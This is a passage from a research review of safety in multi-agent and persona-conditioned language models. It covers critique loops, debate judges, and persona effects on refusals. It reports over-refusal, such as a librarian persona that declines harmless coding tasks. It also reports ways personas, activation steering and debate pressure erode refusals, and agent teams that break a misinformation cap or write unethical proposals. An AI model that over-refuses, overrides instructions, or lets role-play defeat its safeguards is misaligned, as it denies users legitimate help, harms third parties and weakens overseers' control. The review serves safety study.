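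Whether a reviewing agent checks the evidence may matter more than how persuasive or senior the reporting agent is. *EAIR* (2026) ran 480 episodes in which an agent reported the same wrong conclusion but was presented as a vice-president, a senior lawyer, an intern or an agent with no title. Outcomes varied with whether the reviewing agent opened the underlying evidence, not with the reporter's rank. But the reviewers chose whether to open it, so those that did may have differed from the rest in other ways. A senior title could still do harm if it makes reviewers less likely to check.

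### When only one agent refuses

A lone refusing agent can also persuade the others. In the experiments of Tan and colleagues, messages in favour of the safe option succeeded about as often on average as messages against it (54.2% and 52.2%), though the two rates come from different questions. GPT-4o was about twice as likely to accept a correction as to abandon a safe answer, but five of the seven open models were easier to mislead than to correct. GPT-4o's correction rate comes from only about 70 questions, because the model answered the rest safely at the start.

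Those corrective messages were unopposed. To change the majority in a group of three, a lone refusing copy has to persuade at least one of two copies that support each other. In the debate experiment, a lone dissenter rarely persuaded the others. But that result covers all kinds of questions, and a well-trained refusal might do better than a minority view on a question of fact.

A refusal may not need a long explanation to be persuasive. Across knowledge and safety questions, messages that only stated the correct answer corrected 84.4% of the open models' mistakes, slightly more than messages that gave evidence. On the GPT models, however, adding evidence raised the rate from 78.1% to 85.8%. A short refusal would also still have to compete with longer messages in a shared discussion, and some teams do not pass a refusing agent's message to the other agents.

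A persuasive refuser could also lead the group to refuse harmless requests. Reviewers in the safety panel went along with most pushes towards "unsafe", even on benign items. The persuasion experiments did not include harmless requests that only look dangerous, so it is unknown how much over-refusal one refusing agent would spread through conversation.

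## Critique and debate that revise an answer

In many systems, a copy of the model drafts an answer, a critic lists its faults, and a copy rewrites it. This *critique loop* can lower or raise harmful compliance, depending on which faults the critic looks for and how many of the first drafts were harmful.

### The steps of the loop

The critic receives the request, the draft and usually a list of principles, such as a rule against helping with crime. It writes down where the draft falls short. The writer uses this criticism to revise the draft, and the new version can go through another round. The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if the critic finds no further problems.

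In self-critique, one copy of the model writes an answer, gives feedback on it and rewrites it. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) describes a well-known version called Self-Refine. A second copy can instead criticise a draft it didn't write, though it shares the writer's blind spots. In a debate with a judge, two or more agents argue and another decides. The judge may be allowed to reject an answer outright, whereas a critic in a simple loop can only ask for changes.

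### Constitutional AI: revisions as training data

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used self-critique to train a model without human labels for harmful answers. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, so its first answers to harmful prompts were usually harmful. The model criticised each answer against one of 16 written principles, drawn at random, and then rewrote it. It made four successive revisions for each of about 183,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a new model on the results.

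The researchers scored each version of an answer with models that predict which answers people would prefer. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision, while helpfulness scores fell. In the samples they read, the researchers found that the first revision had removed most of the harm and that the benefit of later revisions was less obvious. Using more principles did not raise the harmlessness scores.

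In large models, most of the effect came from the instruction to remove harmful content rather than from the critique. When the researchers skipped the critique and asked directly for a less harmful version, large models did about as well, but small ones did worse. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the drafts.

A model trained on the revisions answers in one pass, without a critic. One bad revision does little damage among hundreds of thousands of examples, and Bai and colleagues mixed in ordinary helpful answers to limit the loss of helpfulness. The trained model was less harmful than the helpful-only model but more harmful than one trained on human labels. A second stage of training, guided by a model's own judgements of harm, then produced models less harmful than both. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking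 in RLAIF* (2026) describes the use of debate during training to discourage models from earning high scores without doing the task well.

At run time, the revision goes straight to the user, so a single bad critique can spoil an answer. Bai and colleagues' critic revised a helpful-only model's drafts, which contained plenty of harm to remove. But most current models already refuse many harmful requests, and a critic can make a refusal worse.

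### RedDebate: revising answers at run time

*RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025) tested critique at run time with teams of three different models. The models answered a harmful prompt separately, then read one another's answers and responded again, for three rounds in total. A safety classifier, LlamaGuard, labelled every answer as safe or unsafe. It agreed with human labels on 87% of a sample of 315 answers.

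The researchers compared plain debate with two variants. In one, a "devil" agent attacked every answer and an "angel" agent supported it, whether or not it was safe. In the other, a questioner (GPT-4o mini) asked the debaters to justify their claims. One team of debaters combined small models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3.5-mini), and the other combined larger ones (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 8B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1). Both teams responded to direct harmful requests from HarmBench and to harmful requests hidden in dialogues from CoSafe.

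| Unsafe answers | HarmBench, small models | HarmBench, larger models | CoSafe, small models | CoSafe, larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 38.7% | 44.4% | 7.4% | 8.1% |
| Private revision, no principles | 32.9% | 37.0% | 7.0% | 7.9% |
| Plain debate | 28.8% | 34.7% | 6.5% | 6.8% |
| Debate with devil and angel | 24.9% | 36.4% | 5.9% | 6.9% |
| Debate with questioner | 21.0% | 28.9% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
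| Self-critique with written principles | 15.4% | 8.3% | 8.1% | 11.2% |
| Questioner and stored lessons | 15.2% | 6.4% | 3.1% | 3.4% |

Private revision is the right control for plain debate. Compared with it, plain debate lowered the HarmBench rate by only 2 to 4 points. Most of the improvement among the small models came from Mistral, the least safe, whose rate fell from 48.5% to 37.2%. The rate for Llama, the safest, rose from 19.1% to 21.3%, so it did slightly worse after reading the others' answers than when working alone.

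Even this modest gain contrasts with results on factual questions. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies of one model did at least as well when they corrected themselves alone as when they debated. On one set of hard arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 61.0% with self-correction and 58.8% with debate. RedDebate mixed three models, so its debaters had more to learn from one another.

Self-critique with written principles did much better on HarmBench than any debate without memory, but the comparison is uneven because the debate rates average all three rounds, including first answers written before any exchange. Self-critique averaged about 8% for each of Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek-R1. Those averages can't include unrevised drafts, because a first round at 44.4% alone would bring a three-round average to at least 14.8%. In a separate test with a small Llama model as questioner, the debate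 rates for the last round alone were 9.4% for Gemma, 14.9% for Qwen and 57.9% for DeepSeek-R1, so self-critique still did better on direct requests, especially for DeepSeek-R1.

Drawing more answers does not fully explain the debate gains. When each of the larger models answered HarmBench requests five times separately, 42.7% of the answers were unsafe, compared with 28.9% in the debate with a questioner. These samples also give a rare direct measurement of how a veto would work on open requests. A veto triggered by one safe answer would still fail on 29.7% of prompts, because all five answers were unsafe. If each answer had independently had a 42.7% chance of being unsafe, all five would have been unsafe on only 1.4% of prompts.

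Asad and colleagues also tested a team of much larger models. Over three rounds of plain debate, the share of unsafe answers fell from 5.5% to 0.5% for Grok-4, from 28.3% to 2.5% for the full DeepSeek-R1 and from 9.0% to 1.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without a private-revision control for this team, we can't tell how much of the reduction the debate caused.

### What the memory added

The system in the last row of the table also kept a memory. After any debate that included an unsafe answer, another model wrote a short lesson about what had gone wrong. For each new request, the system added the five most relevant lessons to the debaters' prompts.

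For the small models on HarmBench, these lessons reduced the unsafe rate more than debate did. With a single round, in which the models never read one another's answers, lessons cut the rate from 36.8% to 16.5%. Three rounds of debate without lessons cut it only to 28.9%. Combining lessons with three rounds of debate cut it to 11.7%, but extending the debate to five rounds raised it to 18.4%.

The lessons also reduced unsafe answers to prompts other than those that produced them. Qwen3 8B, answering once, gave unsafe answers to 41.5% of the prompts in WildJailbreak, a set written to get around safety training. With lessons from HarmBench, the rate fell to 6.5%. A developer could use debate to find mistakes and then give the lessons to a single model, much as Anthropic used revisions to train one.

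Another kind of memory turned past failures into rules that reject similar requests before any debater answers. Together with the questioner, it cut unsafe answers on HarmBench to 3.6% for the small models and 0.2% for the larger ones. These rates mostly measure how well the rules filter requests, rather than what the models learned from debate.

Some forms of memory increased over-refusal. When the researchers both stored lessons as text and trained the models on them, Mistral's rate of fully answering the harmless prompts in XSTest fell from 73.6% to 59.6% and Phi's fell from 80.8% to 72.8%, while Llama's rose slightly. Storing the lessons only as text made almost no difference. This test compared models with and without memory, so it doesn't show whether debate itself causes over-refusal.

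### Critics, defenders and judges

Debate can also grade an answer without rewriting it. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a critic argued that a response was unsafe, a defender challenged the critic, and a judge decided. Before the debate, the system screened out obvious refusals and chose five safety issues for both sides to discuss. The debate stopped early if the two sides reached the same risk level or began to repeat themselves.

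The researchers tested the system on 11,100 human-labeled responses, most of them from attempts to bypass a model's safety training. The table gives agreement as kappa scores, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no debate | 0.571 |
| Qwen3-14B, one round | 0.696 |
| Qwen3-14B, three rounds | 0.733 |
| Qwen3-14B, five rounds | 0.722 |
| Qwen3-14B, earlier multi-agent method | 0.555 |
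| GPT-4o alone | 0.759 |

One round produced about three-quarters of the gain. Three rounds brought the small model close to GPT-4o at 46% of the cost, but a stronger single judge was slightly better. The debate cost more than three times as much as the version without it, and the comparison doesn't include a vote among several separate judgements at the same cost. GPT-4o may have had a small advantage, because the researchers rechecked human labels that differed widely from its scores or another model's. However, the final reviewers could not see those scores.

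*RADAR* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gave four models different roles. GPT-5 checked for explicit rule violations, Grok-3 looked for disguised harm, Llama 3.1 8B criticised both, and DeepSeek-R1 then decided. On 800 difficult cases labelled by experts, the system was right 97.4% of the time, compared with 90.2% for the best single judge. The same four models reached 91.8% when they voted separately and 92.6% when they debated without roles and then voted.

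Debate alone added less than a point, and the specialised roles appear to have added almost five. But the version without roles also replaced the final arbiter with a majority vote, so some of that gain may come from the arbiter. Accuracy and kappa also combine false alarms with harmful misses, so neither comparison shows which kind of error the debates reduced.

### When one role dominates

Specialised roles can also make grades worse. *Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) paired a strict judge with a lenient one, both running on the same model. The two scored 600 Korean essays and 700 news summaries from 1 to 5, then revised their scores over four more rounds after reading each other's scores and reasons. The system averaged their final scores.

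Across six models, the pair's scores were further from human scores than a single judge's, although a developer might expect the two biases to cancel. The typical error (root mean square) rose from 0.64 to 0.94 points on essays and from 0.68 to 0.81 on summaries. The pair also did worse at ranking the texts.

The strict judge influenced the consensus score more than the lenient judge did. On essays, the average human score was 3.49. Working alone, the lenient judge scored slightly above this average and the strict judge scored 0.75 points below it. Their consensus was 0.59 points below the average, although the midpoint of their separate scores was only 0.33 points below. On summaries, the consensus was also closer to the strict judge's score.

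The pair's agreement was therefore a poor guide to accuracy. With Qwen3.5-9B, the judges began a full point apart on essays and almost agreed after one exchange, but on a score well below the human one. When Song and colleagues gave both judges the same neutral instructions, the error was 0.73 on essays and 0.69 on summaries, much closer to the single judge's. The unequal roles caused most of the added error, though not in every model. Gemma 3 27B was almost as accurate on essays in a strict–lenient pair as it was alone.

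A strict critic could have a similar effect in a safety debate and cause false alarms, although safety labels differ from essays. The reviewers in the safety panel already followed most pushes towards "unsafe". Agents' titles and speaking order could add to this. In *Belief in Authority*, agents presented as experts influenced a group of evaluators more than agents with formal rank did. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* that the order of viewpoints changed the results of debates on reasoning tasks.

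The two safety systems may have avoided the problem because a separate judge read both sides and decided, instead of averaging two scores that had already converged. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

### How revision can make an answer more harmful

Self-critique lowered the unsafe rate on HarmBench but raised it on CoSafe, from 7.4% to 8.1% for the small models and from 8.1% to 11.2% for the larger ones. The increase was largest for the small DeepSeek-R1, from 5.5% to 13.1%. The rate rose on CoSafe possibly because most answers were already safe, so the critic had more chances to make a safe answer unsafe than to fix an unsafe one.

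If a share u of the drafts is unsafe, and revision repairs a share a of the unsafe drafts but spoils a share b of the safe ones, the unsafe share after revision is

u(1 − a) + (1 − u)b

Suppose that revision repairs 60% of unsafe drafts and spoils 5% of safe ones. These rates are invented, but they show how the same critic can help on one set of requests and do harm on another. If 38.7% of drafts are unsafe, as on HarmBench, revision lowers the unsafe share to 18.5%. If 7.4% are unsafe, as on CoSafe, revision raises it to 7.6%. In general, revision helps only if the unsafe share of drafts, u, is greater than b / (a + b), where a is the repair rate and b is the spoilage rate. Here that threshold is 7.7%. A model with safer drafts therefore needs a critic with a lower spoilage rate, if the repair rate stays the same.

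A model can replace a safe draft with an unsafe answer when it responds to criticism. In RedDebate, Llama and Phi often began with short, cautious answers to harmful requests, then produced unsafe ones as they engaged with the other agents or answered their questions. The devil and angel roles caused the most of these changes. The questioner role caused fewer, but they came sooner.

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, a model's replies became less safe even as more of the simulated user's messages became harmless. The paper suggests that the model's earlier concessions made its later replies less safe. In a critique loop, a draft that contains some harmful help could have the same effect on the next version.

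Longer private reasoning can make a model give more harmful answers even without a critic. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) tested three Qwen3 models on 2,000 harmful requests with thinking mode off and on. Thinking raised the share of harmful answers from 35.4% to 41.4% in the 8-billion-parameter model, from 32.3% to 35.6% in the 14-billion-parameter model and from 30.9% to 41.5% in the 32-billion-parameter model. The paper suggests that extra reasoning gives a model more chances to justify an unsafe response. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) counts cases of a related failure, where a model wavers or adds harmful material while it reasons, even if it has recognised the danger.

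A critic that works as intended can also make an answer more harmful. Most critics in ordinary systems, like code reviewers in software teams, look for missing steps, unclear wording or unmet requirements. Fixing these faults in a phishing email makes it more effective, and a critic given a refusal will find that everything the user asked for is missing. Self-Refine brought large gains on qualitative tasks and almost none in mathematics, so repeated critique and revision may be better at polishing an answer than at detecting a wrong premise.

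None of these experiments told a critic to aim for completeness and then measured harmful compliance, so the size of this effect is unknown. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) found that placing the same model in different scientific agent systems sometimes raised harmful compliance and sometimes lowered it, even for direct requests. But those systems changed much more than the review step.

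### The critic's goal, independence and power to stop

The critic's goal matters because writers tend to do what critics ask. *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026) measured this in a loop that cleaned data tables. The writer acted on 95.3% of the critic's demands, and 51.9% of the changes added through debate addressed problems that did not exist. Debate improved results by 3.2 percentage points on hard tasks, where the first attempt was poor, but worsened them by 6.3 points on easy ones. The writer acted on only 60.3% of the demands when it required the critic to cite evidence in the data.

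A safety critic needs a similar rule for both removing and adding content. It should identify the harmful part of a draft before asking for its removal, and a demand for more detail should not override a refusal. The principles in Constitutional AI met the basic requirement because they directed every critique at harm rather than completeness.

Independence helps a critic notice faults that the writer missed. Chen and colleagues report that models judging their own output had a rate of harmful misses at least 11.4% higher than RADAR's. But RADAR combines four models, so the comparison also includes the benefit of using a group. Their accuracy figures allow a fairer comparison between each model judging its own output and the average of four other general-purpose judges on the same output. GPT-5 was about 3 points less accurate than the other judges and Grok-3 about 6 points less, while Llama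 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 were no less accurate. Using another model as critic therefore helps in some cases, but the gain may be small.

Differences between the debaters' answers may matter more than differences between their names. In RedDebate, teams whose first answers differed more in meaning corrected more of their unsafe answers. Copies of one model will usually give less varied answers.

Even an independent critic that recognises the harm may fail to correct it. Asad and colleagues teamed GPT-OSS-20B, which refuses almost all direct harmful requests, with Grok-3-mini and the small DeepSeek-R1. One prompt asked for a persuasive social media post with a false allegation about a person's part in the 2021 Capitol riot. In the first round, GPT-OSS refused while the other two wrote the post. In the second, Grok changed its answer to stress uncertainty and the need to check the facts, and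 suggested that GPT-OSS explain its refusal. DeepSeek-R1 read the same refusal but kept producing harmful content.

GPT-OSS mostly repeated short refusals and did not discuss the other agents' answers. DeepSeek-R1 was still no less safe on average when debating with it. Its unsafe rate on HarmBench in plain debate was 37.0% in a team that included GPT-OSS and 40.1% with Gemma and Qwen, which participated more fully. But one agent's refusal does not prevent the others from complying unless the system gives it more weight than an ordinary comment. GPT-OSS gave unsafe answers to 1.4% of HarmBench requests in plain debate, so a team that treated its refusals as final would have had very little harmful compliance. If the system instead output DeepSeek-R1's last answer, GPT-OSS's refusals would not have blocked any harmful answers.

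The stopping rule can provide some of this power. Asad and colleagues tried ending a debate as soon as all three answers in a round were safe, which removed 1,686 of 3,600 responses. This left the system fewer late failures to learn from, and the unsafe rate with stored lessons rose from 16.0% to 17.8%. For a system that only has to answer users, stopping early also prevents later questions from turning those safe answers into unsafe ones. A loop that runs until a critic approves the answer lacks this protection, because a critic that requires a complete answer will keep sending a refusal back. Ending the loop at the first refusal would prevent this, but it would also make every mistaken refusal final.

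## Personas given to the answering model

Critics and debaters get their goals from the roles in their prompts, and a developer can also give a role to the model that answers the user. A *persona* is an identity or character given to the model, such as a nurse, a vampire or a safety monitor. It usually goes in the system prompt, the instructions that a model reads before the user's first message. The model then tends to write what that character would write, which may conflict with its training to refuse. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) describes a model that refused a request when it had no persona but, as a "Medical Researcher", wrote a detailed clinical document with weaker grounding for its claims.

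The model's training can also override the persona. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that safety training makes models less convincing as villains. Some personas change little except style. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), agents that differed only in their personas gave much the same core advice in different tones, though some answers were more complete than others. On a harmful request, that difference in completeness could mean full rather than partial compliance.

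### Refusals over a long conversation

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested how personas affect refusals as a conversation goes on. They assigned eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000, to seven models, ranging from small versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen3 to Gemini 2.5 Flash. In conversations of just over 100 rounds, the user either interviewed the character or asked for ordinary help, such as with recipes and travel plans. At ten points in each conversation, the researchers asked the model each of the 450 XSTest questions separately. The control was the same model in the same kind of conversation without a persona.

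At the start of conversations, models with personas refused fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones than the control. As the conversations continued, they refused more harmful requests, until they matched or passed the control. Their refusals of harmless requests rose during interviews and fell during ordinary tasks.

The researchers plotted the refusal rates without listing them, but they estimated how the effects varied with model size. They sorted the models into three size classes, with Gemini as the largest. Each step up in size narrowed the gap between persona and control on harmful requests by about 5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 8) and reduced the change between the first and last rounds by about 9 points. Significant gaps remained even in Gemini.

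The refusals probably recovered because the persona faded. By the last round, 41% fewer word patterns distinguished persona answers from control answers. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation diluted the persona prompt. The recovery is consistent with the finding that single models became less safe in long adversarial conversations, because here the user asked for nothing harmful before the test question.

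The early gap probably overstates how much harmful help the personas gave. The judge model counted only explicit refusals as refusals, so a joke or digression in character counted as compliance. Asked how to shoot a politician, a small Gemma model playing the office manager Michael Scott talked about exposing the politician's lack of connection with the people. Some of the over-refusal was also role-play. As the sarcastic teenager Juno MacGuff, Gemini declined to give Minnie Mouse's address, saying it was not a Disney character's assistant. The prompt also told every model to stay in character, even if the user asked whether it was an AI, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the character from that of the instruction.

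### Persona and refusal inside the model

Researchers can find patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to a trait or behaviour. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identified one for the default assistant character that most chat models present, and found that both prompts and some ordinary conversations can move a model away from it. Refusal also has a pattern. If a persona worked only by reducing refusal, the persona's pattern would be close to the opposite of the refusal pattern.

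Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found that the patterns for a "compliant" persona and for refusal are mostly separate in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The similarity between the two patterns was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, where −1 would mean exact opposites and 0 no relation. The researchers then strengthened the persona pattern directly and measured refusals on 313 harmful prompts. To check that any change came from the persona, they removed its pattern at a later stage of processing and, as a control, removed a random pattern instead.

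| Condition | Llama refusals | Qwen refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona strengthened | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Persona strengthened, then removed | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Persona strengthened, random pattern removed | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Only removing the persona pattern restored refusals, so the effect was specific to that pattern. The drop in refusals did not produce an equal rise in harmful help. In Llama, with the persona strengthened, 56% of answers were incoherent or otherwise degenerate, and 42% got past the refusal.

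Zhong and Li conclude that the persona blocks a refusal the model has already formed. Strengthening the refusal pattern late in processing restored some refusals, but strengthening it early did not. However, they had added the persona pattern at a late stage, so it could hardly have acted earlier. The test shows that a persona pattern can block a refusal at that stage, but not that a persona written in a prompt normally works this way. Both models tested were also small.

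A test of defences against role-play requests also suggests that the two patterns are separate. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), the harmful rate was 38.0% when only refusal was strengthened and 17.5% when the persona was also weakened. The patterns pointed in similar directions in transformers, but in partly opposite directions in models built without the usual transformer design. The transformer result differs from Zhong and Li's result for two transformers, perhaps because the personas were different.

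### One persona, two models

A persona can make one model refuse while barely affecting another. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 twelve programming tasks, with five attempts at each. The models worked without a persona, as one of two software engineers, or as a research librarian called Linnea. Linnea's description was several paragraphs long and did not mention coding or declining work.

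When Claude answered as Linnea, its average score on the programming tests fell from 0.92 to 0.67. It added an in-character disclaimer to 55 of its 60 answers, such as that it was a librarian and not a software developer. Twelve answers contained no code and scored zero, which accounts for about three-quarters of the fall. GPT-5.5 gave no such disclaimers and always wrote code, apart from one answer that was cut off at the length limit. Its score fell from 0.97 to 0.95.

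Here the persona caused over-refusal, since all the tasks were harmless. The prompt didn't instruct the model to decline, so the identity alone was enough. The engineer personas are harder to interpret. One shortened Claude's answers by 30%, but that engineer was described as usually writing shorter code than his teammates.

Salomon and colleagues counted the disclaimers only after noticing them, so the result needs a planned replication. The difference in the models' test scores was also no longer significant when the analysis allowed for variation between the twelve tasks. But 55 disclaimers against none is a large difference, so a developer can't assume that a persona tested on one model will behave the same way on another. In a mixed group where any one refusal vetoes an answer, a single model that takes its role literally could block harmless work.

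### Protective roles on harmful requests

If a model playing a librarian declines to write code, one playing a safety reviewer might decline more harmful requests. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) compared a "Safety Monitor" persona with both no persona and the average of twelve personas. Eight of the twelve were task experts, such as a mathematician and a writer. The other four were a critic, a helpful assistant, a compliant assistant and the Safety Monitor itself. The table gives the average refusal rate on three sets of harmful requests.

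| Model | No persona | Average of twelve | Safety Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.3% | 59.4% | 67.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.9% | 53.1% | 62.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.5% | 85.3% | 87.4% |

The Safety Monitor persona raised refusals by 2 to 9 points. Averaged across personas, refusals barely changed, though some personas may have raised them while others lowered them. In two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, refusals stayed at or near zero with every persona. Hu and colleagues attribute this to training that had erased the models' refusals, so the personas had none to strengthen.

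Each model normally judged its own answers, so the rates are not comparable between models, and a persona that changed the style of a refusal might also have changed the score. The researchers did not test harmless requests that look alarming, so some of the gain may come from general caution. The expert personas also lowered accuracy on a general-knowledge test, from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a short one and 66.3% with a long one.

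Roles that describe a job can have the opposite effect. In *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025), adding a role such as planner to a harmful question raised harmful compliance above the 9.9% for the question alone. (Dividing the work among such roles is a separate change, which the next section covers.)

### The role's name and its instructions

Most role prompts contain more than a name. The full Safety Monitor description instructed the model to consider the intent behind each request, stay firm against harmful content and avoid needless refusals. Hu and colleagues also tested the role name alone. On JailbreakBench, a set of 79 prompts written to get around safety training, Qwen refused 42 without a persona, 49 with the name alone and 56 with the full description, so the name produced about half of the gain. But each increase was only seven prompts, and the counts differ slightly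 in the main results, where Qwen refused 44 without a persona and 55 with the full description.

Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment*, did the reverse: they changed the name and kept the instruction. The shared prompt told the model that it also held a certain role in private life and must not answer against that role's values or professional conduct. With no role, Qwen3-8B gave safe answers to 54.0% of the prompts in SafeEdit, another set of attempts to bypass safety training. With each of 29 roles, it answered between 73.0% and 78.5% of them safely.

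| Role named in the prompt | Safe answers |
|---|---|
| Mother, teacher or scientist | 78.5% |
| Ethics advisor | 78.0% |
| Engineering director | 78.0% |
| Judge or military commander | 74.5% |
| Legislator or arbitrator | 73.0% |
| No role | 54.0% |

The ethics advisor and the engineering director did equally well. The percentages imply a set of 200 prompts, so the best and worst roles were only 11 prompts apart. Most of the gain therefore probably came from the instruction the roles shared, rather than from the role's name. The name still had some effect, because ethical theories used in place of a role did worse, with deontology reaching 65.5% and consequentialism staying at 54.0%. Zhou and colleagues did not test the instruction without a role, a test that would have shown how much the name adds.

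In their main result, combining the roles of mother and school principal with critics in those same roles cut DeepSeek-V3's unsafe answers on WildJailbreak from 81.4% to 3.6%. The role prompt alone cut them only to 59.0%, so the critics produced most of the reduction. A prompt with written safety principles did better than the role prompt alone, at 53.2%. Across five models on this test, the role prompt alone beat the written principles in two. Like Hu and colleagues, they did not test for over-refusal.

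A more specific role description seems to help. When a model rewrote the role to suit each request, the share of safe answers on SafeEdit rose from 79.5% to 83.0% for Qwen3-8B and from 74.5% to 80.0% for DeepSeek-V3. For developers who can train the model, *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) proposes building a protective role into its weights, so that the role does not depend on a prompt whose effect may fade during a long conversation.

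### What a designer can predict

A designer can expect a protective role to raise refusals somewhat in a model that already refuses some harmful requests, and to do little in one that refuses none. The designer can't tell from the role's label how large the change will be or how it will affect harmless requests. Sometimes the effect is even the opposite of what the label suggests. In *LUDOBENCH* (2026), a test based on the board game Ludo, telling a Claude Haiku model to play safely made it more aggressive. When it could either capture a piece or make a safe move, it captured 88% of the time, up from 66% under neutral instructions. This result is weak evidence about refusals, but it shows that a word like "safe" in a prompt doesn't always make a model cautious.

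To find out what a role contributes, a developer would need to test the model with no persona, with the role's name alone, with its instructions alone and with both. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) also recommends testing a personal name with no traits, to show whether having any identity at all changes refusals. The developer would need to test each version on both harmful and harmless requests, at the start of a conversation and after many rounds, using the model that the system will run on.

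Giving copies different role names may also do little to make their votes independent. In one category of harm in the study by Zhou and colleagues, most of the 29 roles each answered 21 of 23 prompts safely, which suggests that they often failed on the same prompts. In the full system with critics, going from one role to five raised the share of safe answers only from 83.7% to 86.6%.

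## Splitting a task among specialised roles

A persona changes how one model treats a whole request, while roles in a team also divide the request among agents. One agent plans, others do research or write code, and another assembles the result. The most detailed evidence on how this division affects a model's conduct comes from simulated companies staffed by copies of one model. These companies behaved much worse than the same model working alone in some tests and about as well in others.

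### Simulated companies

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks both to teams and to single agents running on the same model, mostly Claude Opus 4.1. In each task, a business goal conflicted with the conduct that the model's developer asks for.

A consultancy handled ten of the twelve tasks. In each, a client asked for a business proposal in a situation based on a real case in which a US federal agency had acted against a company, for example over discriminatory lending or emissions cheating. Managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails, and a communication director wrote the proposal. The other two tasks went to a software team, where a project manager divided the work and coders approved one another's changes. One was to recommend news articles that would attract many views, from a collection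 in which false articles tended to attract more. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

In the consultancy tasks, the single agent's prompt listed the team's roles and asked the model to simulate a discussion among them, so the role names alone can't explain the difference. In the software tasks, the single agent could take more steps than a team member. But the paper does not report matching total computation, so some of the difference may come from the team's extra computation.

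Every result received a business score and an ethics score, each between 0 and 1. Seven models from different developers scored the proposals, using a rubric from consulting competitions for business value and, for ethics, eight principles adapted from the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude. The researchers scored the software by running the programs. The business score measured views or cost, and the ethics score measured misinformation or missed sepsis cases.

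On the consultancy tasks, Opus 4.1 teams scored 0.550 higher than single agents on business and 0.483 lower on ethics. In a blog post about the study, Shen and colleagues give the example of a bank that wanted more profit from its loans. The single agent scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. Part of the business gap comes from the rubric, under which a proposal loses points if it replaces the client's problem with a more ethical one.

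Crowdworkers who rated a sample of 74 proposals also found the teams' work less ethical than the single agents'. They did not know which proposals came from teams, and they were told to ignore cautious wording and judge what each proposal would do if a company followed it. The teams' proposals averaged 0.38 and the single agents' 0.72, compared with 0.42 and 0.85 from the model judges. So the gap is real, though somewhat smaller by human judgement. Only one person rated each proposal, so the study can't show how far two people would have agreed.

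### How much of the gap comes from refusals

Single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on ethics, on the original scale of 1 to 7. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often, and a refusal received close to the top ethics score. When Shen and colleagues removed every refusal, the gap was still 2.27 points, so refusals account for about 22% of the full gap. Most of it arose because the proposals that single agents did write were usually less harmful than those from teams.

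The 22% is a share of a score, and the difference in refusal rates between teams and single agents was probably much larger. The paper does not list those rates, but its averages imply rough limits. Single agents averaged 6.86 when they refused and 5.75 when they didn't. Teams that didn't refuse scored 2.27 points lower than single agents that didn't, for an average of 3.48. Single agents led by 2.92 points overall, so they must have averaged at least 6.40, which means they refused, or turned to a quite different proposal, in at least 59% of runs. If the teams' refusals scored as highly as the single agents', teams refused in at most about 14% of runs.

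Some of the single agents' refusals may have been over-refusal. A bank can raise its lending profits lawfully, and the test included no harmless requests to measure how often each setup refused acceptable work.

### Where the objections went

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to learn why teams of copies did things that a single copy would not. Dividing the work kept some agents from seeing the ethical problem. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised concerns, while those making financial projections or searching the web did their tasks without raising any.

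The software team had a similar problem in one run of the news task. One agent wrote documentation that listed reducing misinformation as a goal, while another wrote ranking code that put the articles most likely to be false at the top. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's recommendations. In the single agent's run it made up 20%, because that agent had built a penalty for misinformation into its ranking. The team's articles drew 4.1 million views, compared with 2.7 million for the single agent's.

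The team's ranking may have been a mistake, since the same order would make sense in a list of articles for moderators to check. The brief capped misinformation at 5%, so the team broke an instruction rather than complied with a harmful request. But the case shows how a constraint can be lost between two agents, and the wider results are consistent with this. Of 50 single-agent programs, 30 combined a model's predictions with fixed safeguards, while 37 of 50 team programs relied on a model's predictions alone.

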